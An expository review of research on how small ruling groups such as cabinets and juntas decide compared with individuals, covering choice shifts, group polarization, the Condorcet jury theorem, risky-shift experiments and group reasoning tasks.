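# Decisions by Small Ruling Groups: Groupthink, Polarization and Risk-Taking

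## How group decisions are compared with individual ones

A ruling group is a small set of people who share the power to decide for a state or another powerful organisation. Examples include cabinets, juntas, politburos, war councils, and the board of a central bank when it sets interest rates. For decades, psychologists, economists and political scientists have compared what small groups decide with what people decide alone. For government, the main question is whether a few people ruling together make milder or more extreme choices than one person ruling alone.

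Colleagues in a ruling group can restrain a reckless ruler, who has to persuade them before acting, but they can also encourage one another to take risks. The most famous research points more to the second effect. James Stoner found in 1961 that groups recommended riskier options than their members had recommended alone, and Irving Janis later used the term "groupthink" for a close-knit group's striving for agreement that crowds out critical appraisal. Other results point the opposite way. Some of these findings do conflict, but much of the disagreement arises because researchers mean different things by "more extreme" and choose different individuals to compare groups with.

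### What "more extreme" can mean

Suppose twenty countries face the same border dispute, ten under a single ruler and ten under a council of five. If the councils send more troops on average than the single rulers do, that is a shifted average. When researchers know what the members of a group privately wanted beforehand, they can compare the group's decision with the average of those private choices. They call the difference a choice shift. It is a risky shift if the group takes more risk than that average, and a cautious shift if it takes less.

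The councils might instead send the same number of troops on average as individuals would, but with a wider spread, some sending none and others the whole army. Anyone worried about catastrophe should care about the spread at least as much as the average, because disasters come from the most extreme decisions.

Or the councils might make more errors, such as believing more often that the neighbour is mobilising when it is not. Measuring error requires a standard of correctness, unlike measuring a shift or a spread. Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer (1996), in *Bias in Judgment*, measured bias as the distance between actual judgments and those of an unbiased person. They concluded from theory and a review of experiments that there is no simple answer to whether groups or individuals are more biased.

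Finally, the councils might be more hostile to outsiders, refusing a deal with the neighbour that a single ruler would have taken.

Asking whether groups are "more extreme" than individuals combines separate questions, because a group can be extreme in one way and moderate in another. In their review *Are Groups more Rational than Individuals?*, Kugler, Kausel and Kocher (2012) found fairly consistent evidence that groups compete harder than individuals, but they called the question of whether groups take more risk "still unresolved".

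### Compared with whom?

Psychologists have mostly compared the group with its average member. This comparison can show a shift even when nobody has changed their mind. Suppose five ministers would each accept a plan if its chance of failure were no higher than 10, 10, 15, 20 and 70 per cent respectively. The average limit is 25 per cent, and the median is 15. If the council adopts the median, it looks ten points more cautious than its average member, but only because one minister accepts far more risk than the others. In a bold council with one unusually timid member, the same procedure would produce a shift towards risk.

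In a laboratory experiment reported in *How individual preferences are aggregated in groups*, Ambrus, Greiner and Pathak had groups of five choose between safer and riskier lotteries. Each member first stated privately what the group should choose, and then the group talked without any set procedure. Chance determined whether the group's choice or one of the private opinions took effect for everybody, so members had reason to take both seriously. The groups were more cautious than the average individual and, on average, very close to their median member. Ambrus and colleagues traced most of the cautious shift to the median member being more cautious than the mean. They suggest this may be why some older experiments found risky shifts and others cautious ones.

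The best member is a much tougher standard than the average member. Collins, in *Group deliberation*, cites a 1982 review of fifty years of research, which found that groups were typically about as accurate as their second-best member. That is better than the average member but worse than the best. Whether the shortfall matters in practice depends on whether anyone could have identified the best member in advance.

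The natural comparison for a ruling group is with its leader, who would otherwise rule alone and may be neither the average nor the best member. Suppose the leader is right about yes-or-no questions 80% of the time and two colleagues are each right 60% of the time, all judging independently. A majority vote among the three is right 74% of the time, which is better than the members' average of 67% but worse than the leader alone. If the leader were right only half the time, the majority would be right 60% of the time, and the group would do better than the leader alone.

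### The decision rule

A group's decision depends as much on its voting rule as on its members' opinions. Under majority rule the larger faction wins, while unanimity gives every member a veto. If disagreement means that nothing is done, requiring unanimity makes action much less likely. Five members who each independently favour an attack with probability 0.6 will all favour it only 8% of the time. If they must agree on something, they have to keep talking until somebody gives way, and arithmetic alone is not enough to predict who will. Chile's military junta, for example, wrote unanimity into its statute in 1974.

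In many governments the leader hears advice and then has the formal power to decide alone. In practice, the process can come close to majority rule if the leader follows what most advisers think, or the leader can decide without being influenced by them.

Kerr and colleagues handled such differences with a "social decision scheme", a table that gives the chance of the group choosing each option for each way its members might initially split. Majority rule is one such table. In another, every option with at least one advocate has an equal chance of winning, which might describe a group that cares more about harmony than about the issue. On intellective tasks, which have a demonstrably right answer, one member who sees the answer may be enough for the group to adopt it. On judgmental tasks, which depend on values or taste, something like majority rule fits the experimental results best. Most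 political decisions look judgmental to the people making them, even when they also depend on facts.

### What grouping does before any psychology enters

Group decisions differ from individual ones even if no member influences another. The table gives the size of three separate effects. The standard deviation of one member's choices, *s*, measures how widely they vary. The correlation between members, *r*, is 0 if their opinions vary independently and 1 if they always move together.

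| Members | Majority takes the risk, each member 0.6 likely to | Majority takes the risk, each member 0.4 likely to | Spread of the averaged choice, *r* = 0 | Spread of the averaged choice, *r* = 0.6 | Confidence after pooling separate evidence, each member at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.400 | 1.00*s* | 1.00*s* | 60% |
| 3 | 0.648 | 0.352 | 0.58*s* | 0.86*s* | 77% |
| 5 | 0.683 | 0.317 | 0.45*s* | 0.82*s* | 88% |
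| 11 | 0.753 | 0.247 | 0.30*s* | 0.80*s* | 99% |

**Majority rule magnifies the way members already lean.** If each member picks the risky option with probability 0.6, independently of the others, a majority picks it with probability 0.648 in a group of three, 0.683 in a group of five and 0.753 in a group of eleven. The figure for three members is the sum of the probability that all three choose the risk (0.216) and the probability that exactly two do (0.432). A cautious lean grows in the same way. Kerr and colleagues compare this to a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A thousand tosses will almost certainly contain more heads than tails, even though any one toss may well come up tails. Their political example is the American presidential election in which Bill Clinton led George Bush by 6 percentage points among voters and by 37 in the electoral college, where nearly every state gives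 all its votes to whoever wins the state.

Groups can choose a risk more often than individuals do even if discussion changes no one's mind. If individuals choose the risk 60% of the time, five-person groups that follow their median member will choose it 68% of the time, which an experimenter could easily mistake for evidence that discussion makes people bolder. Ambrus, Greiner and Pathak (2009), in *Group versus individual decision-making*, an earlier draft of the lottery research, found that whenever more than 60% of individuals preferred one lottery, safe or risky, an even larger share of groups chose it. In 96% of cases the group went with its median member, whether or not the members were allowed to talk. The effect also depends on the decision rule. If every option that at least one member supported had an equal chance, a five-person group with the same 60% lean would take the risk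 only 53% of the time.

When a group votes on two linked decisions, the result can be a pattern that most members reject. Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2016), in *Group decision rules and group rationality under risk*, give the example of a population choosing twice between a safe and a risky lottery, where consistency requires the same answer both times. Thirty per cent choose safe twice, 30% choose risky twice, and 40% inconsistently choose safe and then risky. If groups of three are drawn at random and vote on each choice separately, 57% of the groups will choose safe and then risky, even though most individuals are consistent. This happens because the votes of the two consistent types offset each other, so the inconsistent members decide both votes.

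The same paper has a good method for separating this kind of effect from persuasion. Baillon and colleagues recorded the private choices of 156 students, worked out how groups of three would have voted based on those choices, and compared the results with what actual groups chose after talking. When one lottery was better on any reasonable view but this was hard to spot, both voting and talking helped. In the choices that tested consistency, the voting procedure, rather than discussion, accounted for nearly all of the difference between groups and individuals.

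**Averaging narrows the spread.** Many decisions set an amount, such as how many troops to send or how far to raise interest rates. If the group compromises on the mean of its members' preferences, the variance of its choice is *s*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*, where *n* is the number of members, *s* is the standard deviation of each member's preference, and *r* is the correlation between members' preferences. With five independent members, the standard deviation of the group's choice is 0.45*s*, less than half that of a single ruler's. With a correlation of 0.6 it is 0.82*s*, and even a hundred members would reduce it only to 0.78*s*. A junta of five officers who went through the same academy and read the same briefings therefore gives much less protection against extreme decisions than its size suggests.

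Adams and Ferreira (2010), in *Moderation in Groups*, call this the compromise effect and distinguish it from a membership effect, in which people with extreme opinions may stay out of groups or groups may keep them out. The membership effect could easily make a ruling group more extreme instead, if moderates resign or are purged. Adams and Ferreira also cite their earlier finding that stock returns varied more at firms with powerful chief executives. The compromise effect predicts this, but it may also be that volatile firms give their chief executives more power.

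**A group that pools separate evidence can rightly be more confident than any of its members.** Suppose an option is as likely to be right as wrong before anyone looks into it, and each of five advisers then finds an independent piece of evidence that leaves him 60% confident in it. Odds of 60 to 40 are 1.5 to 1. Because the evidence is independent, these odds can be multiplied, giving 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, and the group should be 88% confident. If one of the five had found equally strong evidence against the option, the group should be 77% confident. But if all five read the same report, they have only one piece of evidence, and the group should still be 60% confident. A council that doesn't ask where its advisers' confidence comes from may wrongly reach 88% anyway.

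A group that goes further than any of its members wanted is not necessarily irrational. Sobel (2014), in *On the relationship between individual and group decisions*, shows this for people who share the same goal and pool everything they know. In his leading example, the members estimate an unknown quantity from noisy signals, and each one sensibly adjusts the estimate towards what was expected beforehand. For instance, if the expected value is 0, all five members get a signal of 10, and the noise in one signal is as large as the prior uncertainty, each member alone would say 5. Averaging their answers would still give 5, but if they pool their signals they should say 8.3, because five agreeing signals deserve more trust than one. Sobel proves that, without restrictions on what kind of information people hold, almost any combination of individual recommendations and group decision is compatible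 with everybody being rational.

Pooling information can also make decisions vary more. *Group Polarization in a Model of Information Aggregation* sets out conditions under which the best decisions of well-informed groups vary more than those of individuals. The example with five signals meets these conditions. Over many repetitions, the standard deviation of one member's answers is 0.71 times the prior uncertainty, compared with 0.55 for a group that averages and 0.91 for a group that pools. The pooling group's answers vary most because its combined evidence justifies moving further from the prior. An extreme decision is therefore weak evidence of bad judgment by itself, and a firmer conclusion would require knowing what information the members held and whether it was really separate.

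### The Condorcet jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, made the classic argument for letting several people decide. If one of two options is correct, and each member independently picks it with the same probability *p*, greater than one half, then the probability that a majority is correct rises as the group grows (counting odd sizes only, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty. Majority voting magnifies the members' lean toward the correct option, just as it magnifies a lean toward the risky one. When five members are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 68% of the time. Voting also magnifies a lean toward the wrong option, so if each member is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 32% of the time.

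Independence is the premise that fails most often. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns that a secret ballot does not secure it. Members who never see each other's votes may still rely on the same witnesses, concepts or mistaken theory, so whatever misleads one is likely to mislead the rest. Suppose a council depends on a single intelligence service whose reports are sound five times out of eight. Each member is right 90% of the time when the report is sound and 10% of the time when it is misleading. Taken alone, each member is right 60% of the time, as before. But a majority of five is now right 62.3% of the time instead of 68.3%, and no council of any size could get above 62.5%, because a large council is right only about as often as the reports are sound.

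Equal competence matters too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a larger group can be less reliable if the added members are worse judges than the existing ones, as with the chief and his two weaker colleagues. The theorem also does not apply where there is no correct option, which may be true of some choices rulers make about what their country should value.

After discussion, members' judgments are no longer independent, because members who share their sources come to think alike. But discussion also gives each member more information, and this gain can outweigh the loss of independence. If the members of a council simply adopt the leader's view, however, their votes add no information, and a unanimous council of eleven is exactly as likely to be right as the leader alone.

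## Experiments on risk: from the risky shift to group polarization

In the 1950s, writers on organisations often expected committees to be timid. William Whyte argued in *The Organization Man* (1956) that committees steer companies towards conservative choices, and other researchers thought a group would settle near the average of its members' opinions. James Stoner, then a master's student in industrial management at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tested these expectations.

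### The choice-dilemma questionnaire

Stoner asked people to advise imaginary characters. Furnham's *Group polarisation and risky decisions* reprints the best-known item, in which Mr A is an engineer, married with one child. Since graduating five years ago he has worked for a large manufacturer, which offers him a job for life, an adequate salary and a generous pension. His pay will probably not rise much before he retires. At a conference, a small new company with a very uncertain future offers him a job. It would pay more from the start, and he might get a share of the ownership if the company held out against its larger competitors. The adviser has to say how likely the company must be to prove financially sound before Mr A should accept. The options are 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 chances in 10, or that he should refuse whatever the odds.

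Researchers score each answer by its number out of ten and count a refusal as 10, so a lower score means accepting more risk. Someone who answers "3 in 10" would have Mr A join a company that is more likely to fail than succeed. The full questionnaire has twelve such items. In another item, from UBC Sauder's *Choice Dilemmas Questionnaire (CDQ)*, Mr B has a severe heart condition and must either change many of his strongest habits or have an operation that could succeed or kill him. Participants first answer alone, then discuss each item in a group until they all agree.

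In *A comparison of individual and group decisions involving risk* (Stoner, 1961), groups accepted lower odds of success than their members had on average. But all the participants were men studying for graduate degrees in industrial management, and future managers may not want to look timid in front of one another. Bem, Kogan and Wallach therefore repeated the experiment in *Group Influence on Individual Risk Taking* (1962) with students who had no such professional reason to look bold, and both men and women shifted towards risk. According to the University of Sussex's *The Risky Shift*, members also gave riskier answers when they answered privately again, and the change lasted two to six weeks later, so they had not merely gone along with the group. Other researchers then found the same small but dependable shift in a dozen countries.

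### Trying it with money and pain

People advising Mr A lose nothing if their advice turns out badly. In *Diffusion of Responsibility and Level of Risk Taking in Groups*, Wallach, Kogan and Bem (1963) tested whether the shift would still occur when choices had real consequences. They brought 336 students to the laboratory in groups of three strangers of the same sex to answer old college entrance questions for money. Before seeing each question, a student chose its difficulty, from one that 10% of test-takers had failed, worth 17 cents, to one that 90% had failed, worth $1.50. The prizes rose with difficulty to keep the expected winnings at about 15 cents, so a harder question meant more risk with no gain on average.

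Every student chose alone for the first five questions. The researchers changed the rules for the next five and measured how much the chosen difficulty shifted. The men's results were as follows.

| Rule for the second five questions | Average shift, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Each man chooses and answers for himself, as before | +2.4 |
| The three agree on a level, and each answers for himself | +5.6 |
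| Each chooses alone, and chance picks one man to answer for all three | −1.6 |
| The three agree on a level, and chance picks one man to answer for all | +9.4 |
| The three agree on a level and pick the man who answers for all | +12.5 |

Responsibility for other people's money made men more cautious when they decided alone, but much bolder when they decided together. Wallach and colleagues explained this by diffusion of responsibility. A man who fails on a question he chose for the others has nobody else to blame, but if all three chose it, they share the blame, so he is more willing to risk failure.

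The experiment is weaker evidence for this explanation than its large numbers make it seem. When each man still answered for himself, agreeing on a level produced a shift only 3.2 points larger than the control group's, and that difference was significant only on a one-sided test. Groups that picked their own representative had a good reason to choose harder questions, since they could send their best mathematician to do the mathematics. That reason does not apply to groups whose representative was chosen at random, but their shift was still large. The women mostly did not shift, except in the groups that picked their representative. Before any discussion, the men were already choosing questions that about 70% of test-takers had failed, which put them on the bold side of the scale.

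The same three psychologists then replaced the risk of losing money with a risk of pain. In *Group Decision-Making Under Risk of Aversive Consequences* (Bem, Wallach and Kogan, 1963), 126 men chose among stimulations that might cause nausea, severe headache or stomach cramps. Pay rose with the chance of the side effect, from $2.80 at 10% to $25 at 90%, but anyone who suffered it would get only a dollar. The researchers never carried out the stimulations, but the men did not know this when they chose. Of 18 groups that had to agree, 16 chose more risk than their members had alone, by a little over 5 percentage points on average. When the members chose privately afterwards, they kept about 4 points of the increase.

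Other men in the experiment only expected a discussion. They became more cautious, by about as much as the real discussions made groups bolder. Bem and colleagues took this as evidence against the idea that men take risks in groups because they admire boldness, since a man who admires boldness should choose boldly when he is about to defend his choice in front of others. The test is not decisive, because these men had not yet heard what the others chose, and a man cannot try to be bolder than his companions until he knows how bold they are. The result does show that the shift depended on the discussion itself and not on the expectation of one. Reckless members also did not seem to be pulling the others toward risk, since the experimenter noticed that groups readily gave way to anyone who especially dreaded a particular side effect.

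Wallach and Kogan (1964), in *The Roles of Information, Discussion, and Consensus in Group Risk Taking*, tested the effects of discussion and consensus separately, using 360 students. Groups that discussed the problems became riskier whether or not they had to agree. Groups that had to agree without discussion ended up near their members' average. The first result is hard to explain by diffusion of responsibility, because people who discuss a question and then answer it separately have no joint decision to share responsibility for.

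### The cautious shifts

A few items on the questionnaire had never produced the usual shift towards risk, and by the late 1960s researchers could write new ones that reliably made groups more cautious. One describes Roger, a young married man with two school-age children and a secure but badly paid job. He has no savings and is thinking of selling his life insurance to buy shares in a little-known company that might triple in value or fall sharply. Most people are wary of the plan before discussion, and groups become warier still. On the item about Helen, a writer of cheap westerns who could risk her time on a serious novel, most people lean towards risk at the start and groups lean further.

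Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni, working in France, showed in 1969 that the pattern extends beyond risk. They had 140 male secondary-school students discuss President de Gaulle, whom the students tended to like, and Americans, whom they tended to dislike. After the discussions, the students liked de Gaulle more and Americans less. This tendency of discussion to move members further in the direction they already leaned is called group polarization, and it covers the cases of both Helen and Roger. David Myers and George Bishop tested it more sharply in 1970 by sorting American high school students into relatively prejudiced and relatively unprejudiced groups before they talked about racial questions. Discussion widened the gap between the two kinds of group.

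Polarization is a change in the opinions of individual members, whereas a choice shift is a difference between the group's decision and those opinions. Hinsz and Davis, in *Persuasive Arguments Theory, Group Polarization, and Choice Shifts* (1984), considered the distinction important. A voting rule can produce a choice shift even when no one has changed their mind, and members can polarize in a discussion that ends without a decision.

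Under polarization, discussion pushes a council further towards war or peace, whichever its members already favoured, so the effect of discussion depends on who gets onto the council. If discussion simply made people bolder, any council would be more dangerous than a single ruler whose views matched its members' average.

### Why discussion moves people

Diffusion of responsibility, at least in its original form, cannot explain why groups become more cautious about Roger's life insurance. It also does little to explain the shift in attitudes toward de Gaulle, since coming to dislike Americans more in a school discussion is not a risky decision. Economists have revived the idea in a form that can explain shifts toward either risk or caution. In a 2006 model by Kfir Eliaz, Debraj Ray and Ronny Razin, a member knows that his own vote may not decide the outcome, and this changes how he weighs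 a risk. Whether he votes more boldly or more cautiously depends on what the group would tend to do anyway.

Roger Brown proposed in 1965 that people admire risk-taking, at least in situations like Helen's. Most think they are somewhat bolder than their peers. A typical adviser would tell Helen to write the novel at a 4 in 10 chance of success, and guess that other people would want 5 or 6 in 10. In the discussion he learns that others are as bold as he is, or bolder, and he accepts longer odds to stay ahead. Social comparison theory extends this to any valued position, including caution where a family's security is at stake. It implies that people should shift after learning one another's answers, even without hearing any reasons. Experiments have found that they do, towards risk on risky items and towards caution on cautious ones, though usually by less than after a real discussion.

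Persuasive arguments theory, developed mainly by Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur, explains polarization by the new arguments people hear in discussion, without assuming that they want to impress anyone. Suppose three ministers are deciding whether to close a border. Each knows two arguments in favour and one against, and no two ministers know the same argument. After they share everything, each knows six arguments in favour and three against. The margin in favour has grown from one argument to three, and all of them are more convinced. If they had all known the same three arguments to begin with, they would have learned nothing new from the discussion, and the theory would predict no shift.

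In that example the ministers are right to become more confident, just as advisers are when they pool separate evidence. But if the ruler chose all three because they wanted the border closed, they may never have looked for arguments against closing it, and their discussion will still convince them.

Social comparison and arguments usually push a group in the same direction, so their effects are hard to separate. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* reports two experiments by Vinokur and Burnstein, with 455 undergraduates, in which the two should have pushed in different directions. Each group contained two subgroups that leaned opposite ways. As the researchers understood social comparison, it should have moved each subgroup further towards its own side. If arguments caused the shifts, each subgroup should have heard reasons it had not considered and moved towards the other. The subgroups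 moved towards each other, by much more than the groups as a whole polarized. They moved less on popular topics, where members had presumably heard most of the arguments before.

This is probably the most useful result for anyone designing a council, because it suggests that people who disagree can moderate one another by talking. It did not settle the theoretical dispute. Glenn Sanders and Robert Baron argued in 1977 that people shift their views because they compare themselves with others, and that arguments only make the shift easier. Burnstein and Vinokur replied in *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* that arguments alone are an adequate explanation.

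Daniel Isenberg's 1986 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of the experiments published up to the early 1980s, found that shifts had an average correlation of about 0.75 with persuasive arguments and about 0.44 with social comparison. These figures measure how closely the shifts followed each process, not how large the shifts were. Isenberg concluded that both processes operate, usually together, and that arguments have the larger effect. The balance seems to depend on the question, with arguments mattering more in deciding whether a defendant is guilty and comparison mattering more in deciding how harsh the sentence should be.

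People can also talk themselves into a stronger opinion. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) varied how often each member of a group spoke about an issue and heard others speak about it. Repeatedly stating an opinion made it more extreme, and the effect was stronger in groups whose members took up and repeated each other's arguments. Repeating an opinion gives the speaker no new evidence, so this part of polarization is hard to defend as reasonable learning, unlike the part that comes from new arguments.

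Self-categorisation theory, which John Turner and his colleagues developed in the 1980s, holds that people who identify with a group move towards the position that best represents it. This position has to be both close to fellow members' opinions and distinct from those of a rival group. The most typical member is the one with the highest ratio of average distance from the rivals to average distance from the other members. If three ministers want to spend 50, 60 and 70 million on defence and their rivals want to spend 45 million, the ratios are 0.33, 1.5 and 1.67, so the minister who wants 70 million best represents the group. If the rivals want to spend 75 million instead, the minister who wants 50 million best represents it.

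The same three people should therefore move in opposite directions depending on whom they compare themselves with. Neither of the other theories predicts this so directly. Michael Hogg, Turner and Barbara Davidson reported in 1990 that groups became more cautious when facing a riskier group, and riskier when facing a more cautious one.

### Doubts about the questionnaire

Dorwin Cartwright, an American social psychologist, reviewed a decade of choice-dilemma research in 1971 and criticized its methods. Researchers usually reported the total score for the twelve items, although groups became riskier on some items and more cautious on others. The total therefore depended on which items the questionnaire contained. With more items that made groups cautious and fewer that made them riskier, the field might have begun with a "cautious shift". It was also doubtful that the answers measured a general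 willingness to take risks rather than opinions about careers, operations and novels. And researchers could learn little from a difference between averages about how any particular group reached its decision.

The last point is serious because a group can record a risky shift just by outvoting one unusually timid member. Lamm, Trommsdorff and Rost-Schaude, in *Group-Induced Extremization*, reviewed several experiments and found that opinions became more extreme mainly where a majority started on one side of the scale and a minority on the other. They concluded that much, though not all, of the effect comes from minorities moving towards the majority. This is still a real change of opinion, but it is less alarming than a whole group moving to a position that none of its members held before.

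### Lotteries for money

Economists returned to the subject in the 2000s with lotteries that paid real money. A lottery has stated odds and prizes, which leaves less to argue about than Mr A's career, and participants lose money if they answer carelessly. The results were mixed. *Can gender diversity prevent risky choice shifts?* (Lima de Miranda, Detlefsen and Schmidt, 2025) lists two earlier studies that found risky shifts (Sutter, 2009; Nieboer, 2015), three that found cautious shifts (Baker et al., 2008; Shupp and Williams, 2008; Masclet et al., 2009) and one that found no systematic difference (Harrison et al., 2013).

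The type of task may explain some of the conflict. In both studies that found risky shifts, people decided how much of a sum of money to put into a risky investment. The cautious shifts came from experiments in which people chose between pairs of lotteries or said what they would pay for one. Polarization might account for this if individuals lean towards risk in the first kind of task and away from it in the second. This is difficult to check, though, because a lottery has no obvious neutral point. A student can be for or against de Gaulle, but no natural line separates a cautious stake from a bold one, so almost any result could be explained as polarization after the fact.

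Ambrus and colleagues compared groups with their median members and found that part of the cautious shift is also arithmetic. Groups don't seem to handle risk more consistently than individuals, either. Baillon and colleagues cite earlier experiments on the Allais paradoxes, pairs of lottery choices in which many people violate the standard theory of rational choice under risk. In those experiments, groups violated the theory as often as individuals did.

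Lima de Miranda and colleagues suspected that the mix of men and women in each group might explain some of the disagreement. They recruited 492 people in the University of Kiel's student canteen and put them in 164 groups of three strangers. Forty-one groups had three women, 44 had two women and a man, 42 had two men and a woman, and 37 had three men. The recruiters controlled the mix without mentioning it, and few participants guessed that it mattered.

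Each group chose one of six lotteries by consensus. The first paid every member €4 for sure. Each of the next four had higher average winnings and more risk than the one before, and the fifth paid each member €8 or €2 on the toss of a coin. The sixth paid €9 or €1, which is riskier than the fifth with no higher average, so it should appeal only to people who enjoy risk. Everyone also chose privately from the same six, some before the group met and some after, and the order made no significant difference. A coin toss then decided whether the group's choice or the private ones would count. There was no time limit, but no group needed more than five minutes.

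Men choosing alone picked lottery 3.97 on average, and women 3.02. Groups of three men averaged 4.19 and groups of three women 2.80, so the gap between the sexes was wider among groups than among individuals. Across all 164 groups, the group's choice was only 0.10 of a step riskier than its members' average, which was not a significant difference. Groups with a majority of men shifted 0.29 of a step towards risk, while groups with a majority of women shifted 0.07 of a step towards caution, though the latter shift was not significant.

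The male-majority groups' shift towards risk was small, at 0.29 of a step from their members' average choice. Between the first lottery and the fifth, each step adds €1 to the better outcome and takes 50 cents off the worse one, so the shift lowered the worse outcome by about 15 cents. The shift was only just significant (*p* = 0.042), and with 79 groups and a standard deviation of 1.45 steps, it was about 1.8 standard errors from zero. These groups also chose more risk than their median member, but that difference was not significant by itself. The evidence is better for the contrast between male-majority and female-majority groups. In regressions that allowed for members' own preferences, male-majority groups shifted significantly further towards risk, whether the shift was measured from the average or the median.

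The averages also hide the fact that most groups did not shift. About 57% chose exactly what their median member had chosen, 24% took more risk and 18% took less. The groups that shifted moved nearly two steps on average, whether toward more risk or less.

Lima de Miranda and colleagues compared the groups' choices with eight possible ways of reaching agreement, such as following the median, the boldest member or a pair with similar opinions. The median matched the choices best, but none of the eight accounted for the extra risk in male-majority groups. In some sessions they also asked whether one person had led the discussion. Leaders in male-majority groups described themselves as more willing to take risks than the other members did, and their lottery choices gave weak evidence of the same difference. Leaders and other members did not differ significantly in female-majority groups. But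 only 39 groups could be used to test whether decisions followed the leader, too few to show whether bold leaders caused the shift.

The result fits some of the older research. Stoner's participants were all men, and so were those who faced the risk of pain, while most of the women in the college-question experiment did not shift. But it does not fit the 1962 study, in which both men and women shifted. The result may also depend on the lotteries, because differences between men and women tend to be larger when one option is completely safe, as it was in Kiel.

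### From strangers to rulers

These experiments can show that discussion *causes* a shift, which is very hard to show with a real cabinet. The researcher knows what each member wanted beforehand, assigns people to groups, and can test the same choice without discussion. Historians don't have the private first opinions of members of dozens of war councils that all faced the same decision.

The participants in these experiments are equals who have just met, talk for a few minutes and will probably never see each other again. Wallach and colleagues suggested that differences in status could block the kind of communication that made their groups bold, leaving only the caution that comes with responsibility for others. On that reasoning, a frightened council under a dictator might be more cautious than a group of three students, provided the dictator is cautious too. Familiarity may increase risk-taking.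 In *The Group Risky Shift Effect as a Function of Affective Bonds*, Runyan had groups choose gambles that involved an outside person. Friends took more risk than strangers, and groups that only gave advice took more risk than groups whose decision was binding. An inner circle of old comrades advising a president has both features. Runyan found no difference between real and hypothetical outsiders, which is mildly reassuring about the questionnaires, although the gambles were very different from decisions about war.

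The stakes for rulers differ from those in the experiments in kind as well as size. A student who chooses the sixth lottery knows the exact odds and bears the loss with two others, while rulers usually have to guess the odds, and much of the loss falls on people outside the room. Bem and colleagues acknowledged that their groups' decisions affected only the members, but thought it would be "most surprising" if governments showed nothing similar.

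Wallach and colleagues described a staff of experts judging ambiguous signs of a nuclear attack, with little time before their own weapons might be destroyed, and questioned the assumption that such experts would restrain one another. Later work on polarization suggests that the danger depends on what the experts think before they talk. Discussion should push them further towards waiting if they privately think the warning is probably false, and towards launching if they already think it is real. A group's initial leaning also matters outside the laboratory, since appeals judges vote further in their party's direction when they sit only with colleagues from the same party. But experiments with lotteries cannot show which way the members of a particular war council lean before they meet.

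## Experiments on reasoning: when groups outperform individuals

When a question has a provable answer, a member who finds it can prove it to the others, and groups usually do better than the average individual. Whether Mr A should leave his safe job has no such answer. How well a group reasons therefore depends heavily on the question. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Do Teams Outperform Individuals?* describes research from 2026 in which 1,231 people worked on 20 tasks, alone or in groups of three or six. The results varied widely from task to task, and on some the teams did far worse than the strongest individual.

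### How truth wins

Some questions have a right answer even though they look like matters of taste. Baillon and colleagues offered students a choice between two lotteries. The first had a 20% chance of €35, a 5% chance of €30 and a 15% chance of €5. The second had a 25% chance of €35, a 10% chance of €10 and a 5% chance of €5. The second is better because it is the first with the €30 prize raised to €35 and two-thirds of the €5 prizes raised to €10. Students may miss this because the first lottery's middle prize is €30 rather than €10. A group member who notices it can convince the others in a sentence, whereas a member who simply enjoys risk has no comparable argument for taking it.

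Psychologists say that "truth wins" when a group adopts the right answer as soon as one member proposes it. If each member would find the answer alone with probability *p*, a group of *n* should then find it with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For three members who each have a 30% chance, the group's chance is 66%. If the same three people voted without explaining their answers, the majority would be right only 22% of the time.

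Irving Lorge and Herbert Solomon proposed this formula in 1955 as a standard for judging groups. In 1932, Marjorie Shaw had found that groups of four solved more puzzles than individuals did. One puzzle was to get three missionaries and three cannibals across a river in a two-person boat without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries. But a group of four has four chances of including someone who can solve it. Cooper and Kagel's *Are Two Heads Better than One?* (2004) cites a review which found that groups sometimes match the truth-wins standard but usually fall below it, so they fail at some problems that one of their members could have solved alone.

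Groups can also find answers that none of their members had. Baillon and colleagues mention an experiment on mathematical problems in which every member of some groups had answered wrongly alone. These groups were more likely to find the right answer if they had to be unanimous than if a majority could decide, probably because a group deciding by majority can stop deliberating as soon as enough members share the same mistake.

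### Breaking a code

Patrick Laughlin and his colleagues found a task on which groups beat their best members. In *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006), ten letters stood for the ten digits in an unknown order. On each trial, the solvers proposed a sum in letters, received the answer in letters, guessed part of the code and learned whether the guess was right. If A + B has a two-letter answer, for example, its first letter must stand for 1, because two different digits add to 17 at most. A cleverer approach is to add all ten letters. The digits from 0 to 9 total 45, so the answer reveals the letters for 4 and 5 at once.

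Groups of three, four and five asked more complex questions than the best of the same number of people working alone, and solved the code in fewer trials. These groups also beat pairs, but groups of five did no better than groups of three. Wiley and Jensen (2006), in *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two*, also found that groups of three beat both pairs and the best individuals on similar code problems.

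A cabinet rarely gets such quick and reliable feedback, but it can sometimes make a question easier to check by dividing it into parts. *Groups Really Do Make Better Decisions* (Starr, 2026) describes three experiments in which Federico Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues asked 900 people to estimate quantities such as the number of steps in a monument. Some groups of four were told to share their guesses and average them. Others were told to break the question into smaller ones, such as the number of floors and the number of steps per floor. The second method gave more accurate answers, though Stafford, in *The wisdom of deliberative crowds*, puts the advantage at only about a quarter of a standard deviation. In the last experiment everyone used the second method, and groups were still more accurate than individuals.

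When a group estimates how many steps a monument has, members can spot a bad assumption about the number of floors even though none of them can prove the answer. They may also be able to spot bad assumptions in an estimate of how many troops an occupation would need, but this is less likely to help them judge whether the occupation is worthwhile.

### Anticipating an opponent

Rulers also have to predict how other people will respond to their decisions. Cooper and Kagel studied this with a game about a firm that has a market to itself. The firm is either efficient or inefficient, with equal probability, and a potential rival doesn't know which. The rival does better to enter the market if the firm is inefficient and to stay out if it is efficient. Before deciding, the rival sees how much the firm produces, on a scale from 1 to 7.

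An efficient firm that ignores the rival will choose 4, which earns the most whether or not the rival enters. But an inefficient firm can also choose 4, and a rival who sees a 4 and cannot tell the two apart should enter. Choosing 6 instead loses the efficient firm 36 points, but an inefficient firm would lose money at 6 even if the rival stayed out, so a rival who sees a 6 can infer that the firm is efficient. The efficient firm then earns 592 points with the rival out, compared with 352 if it had chosen 4 and the rival had entered.

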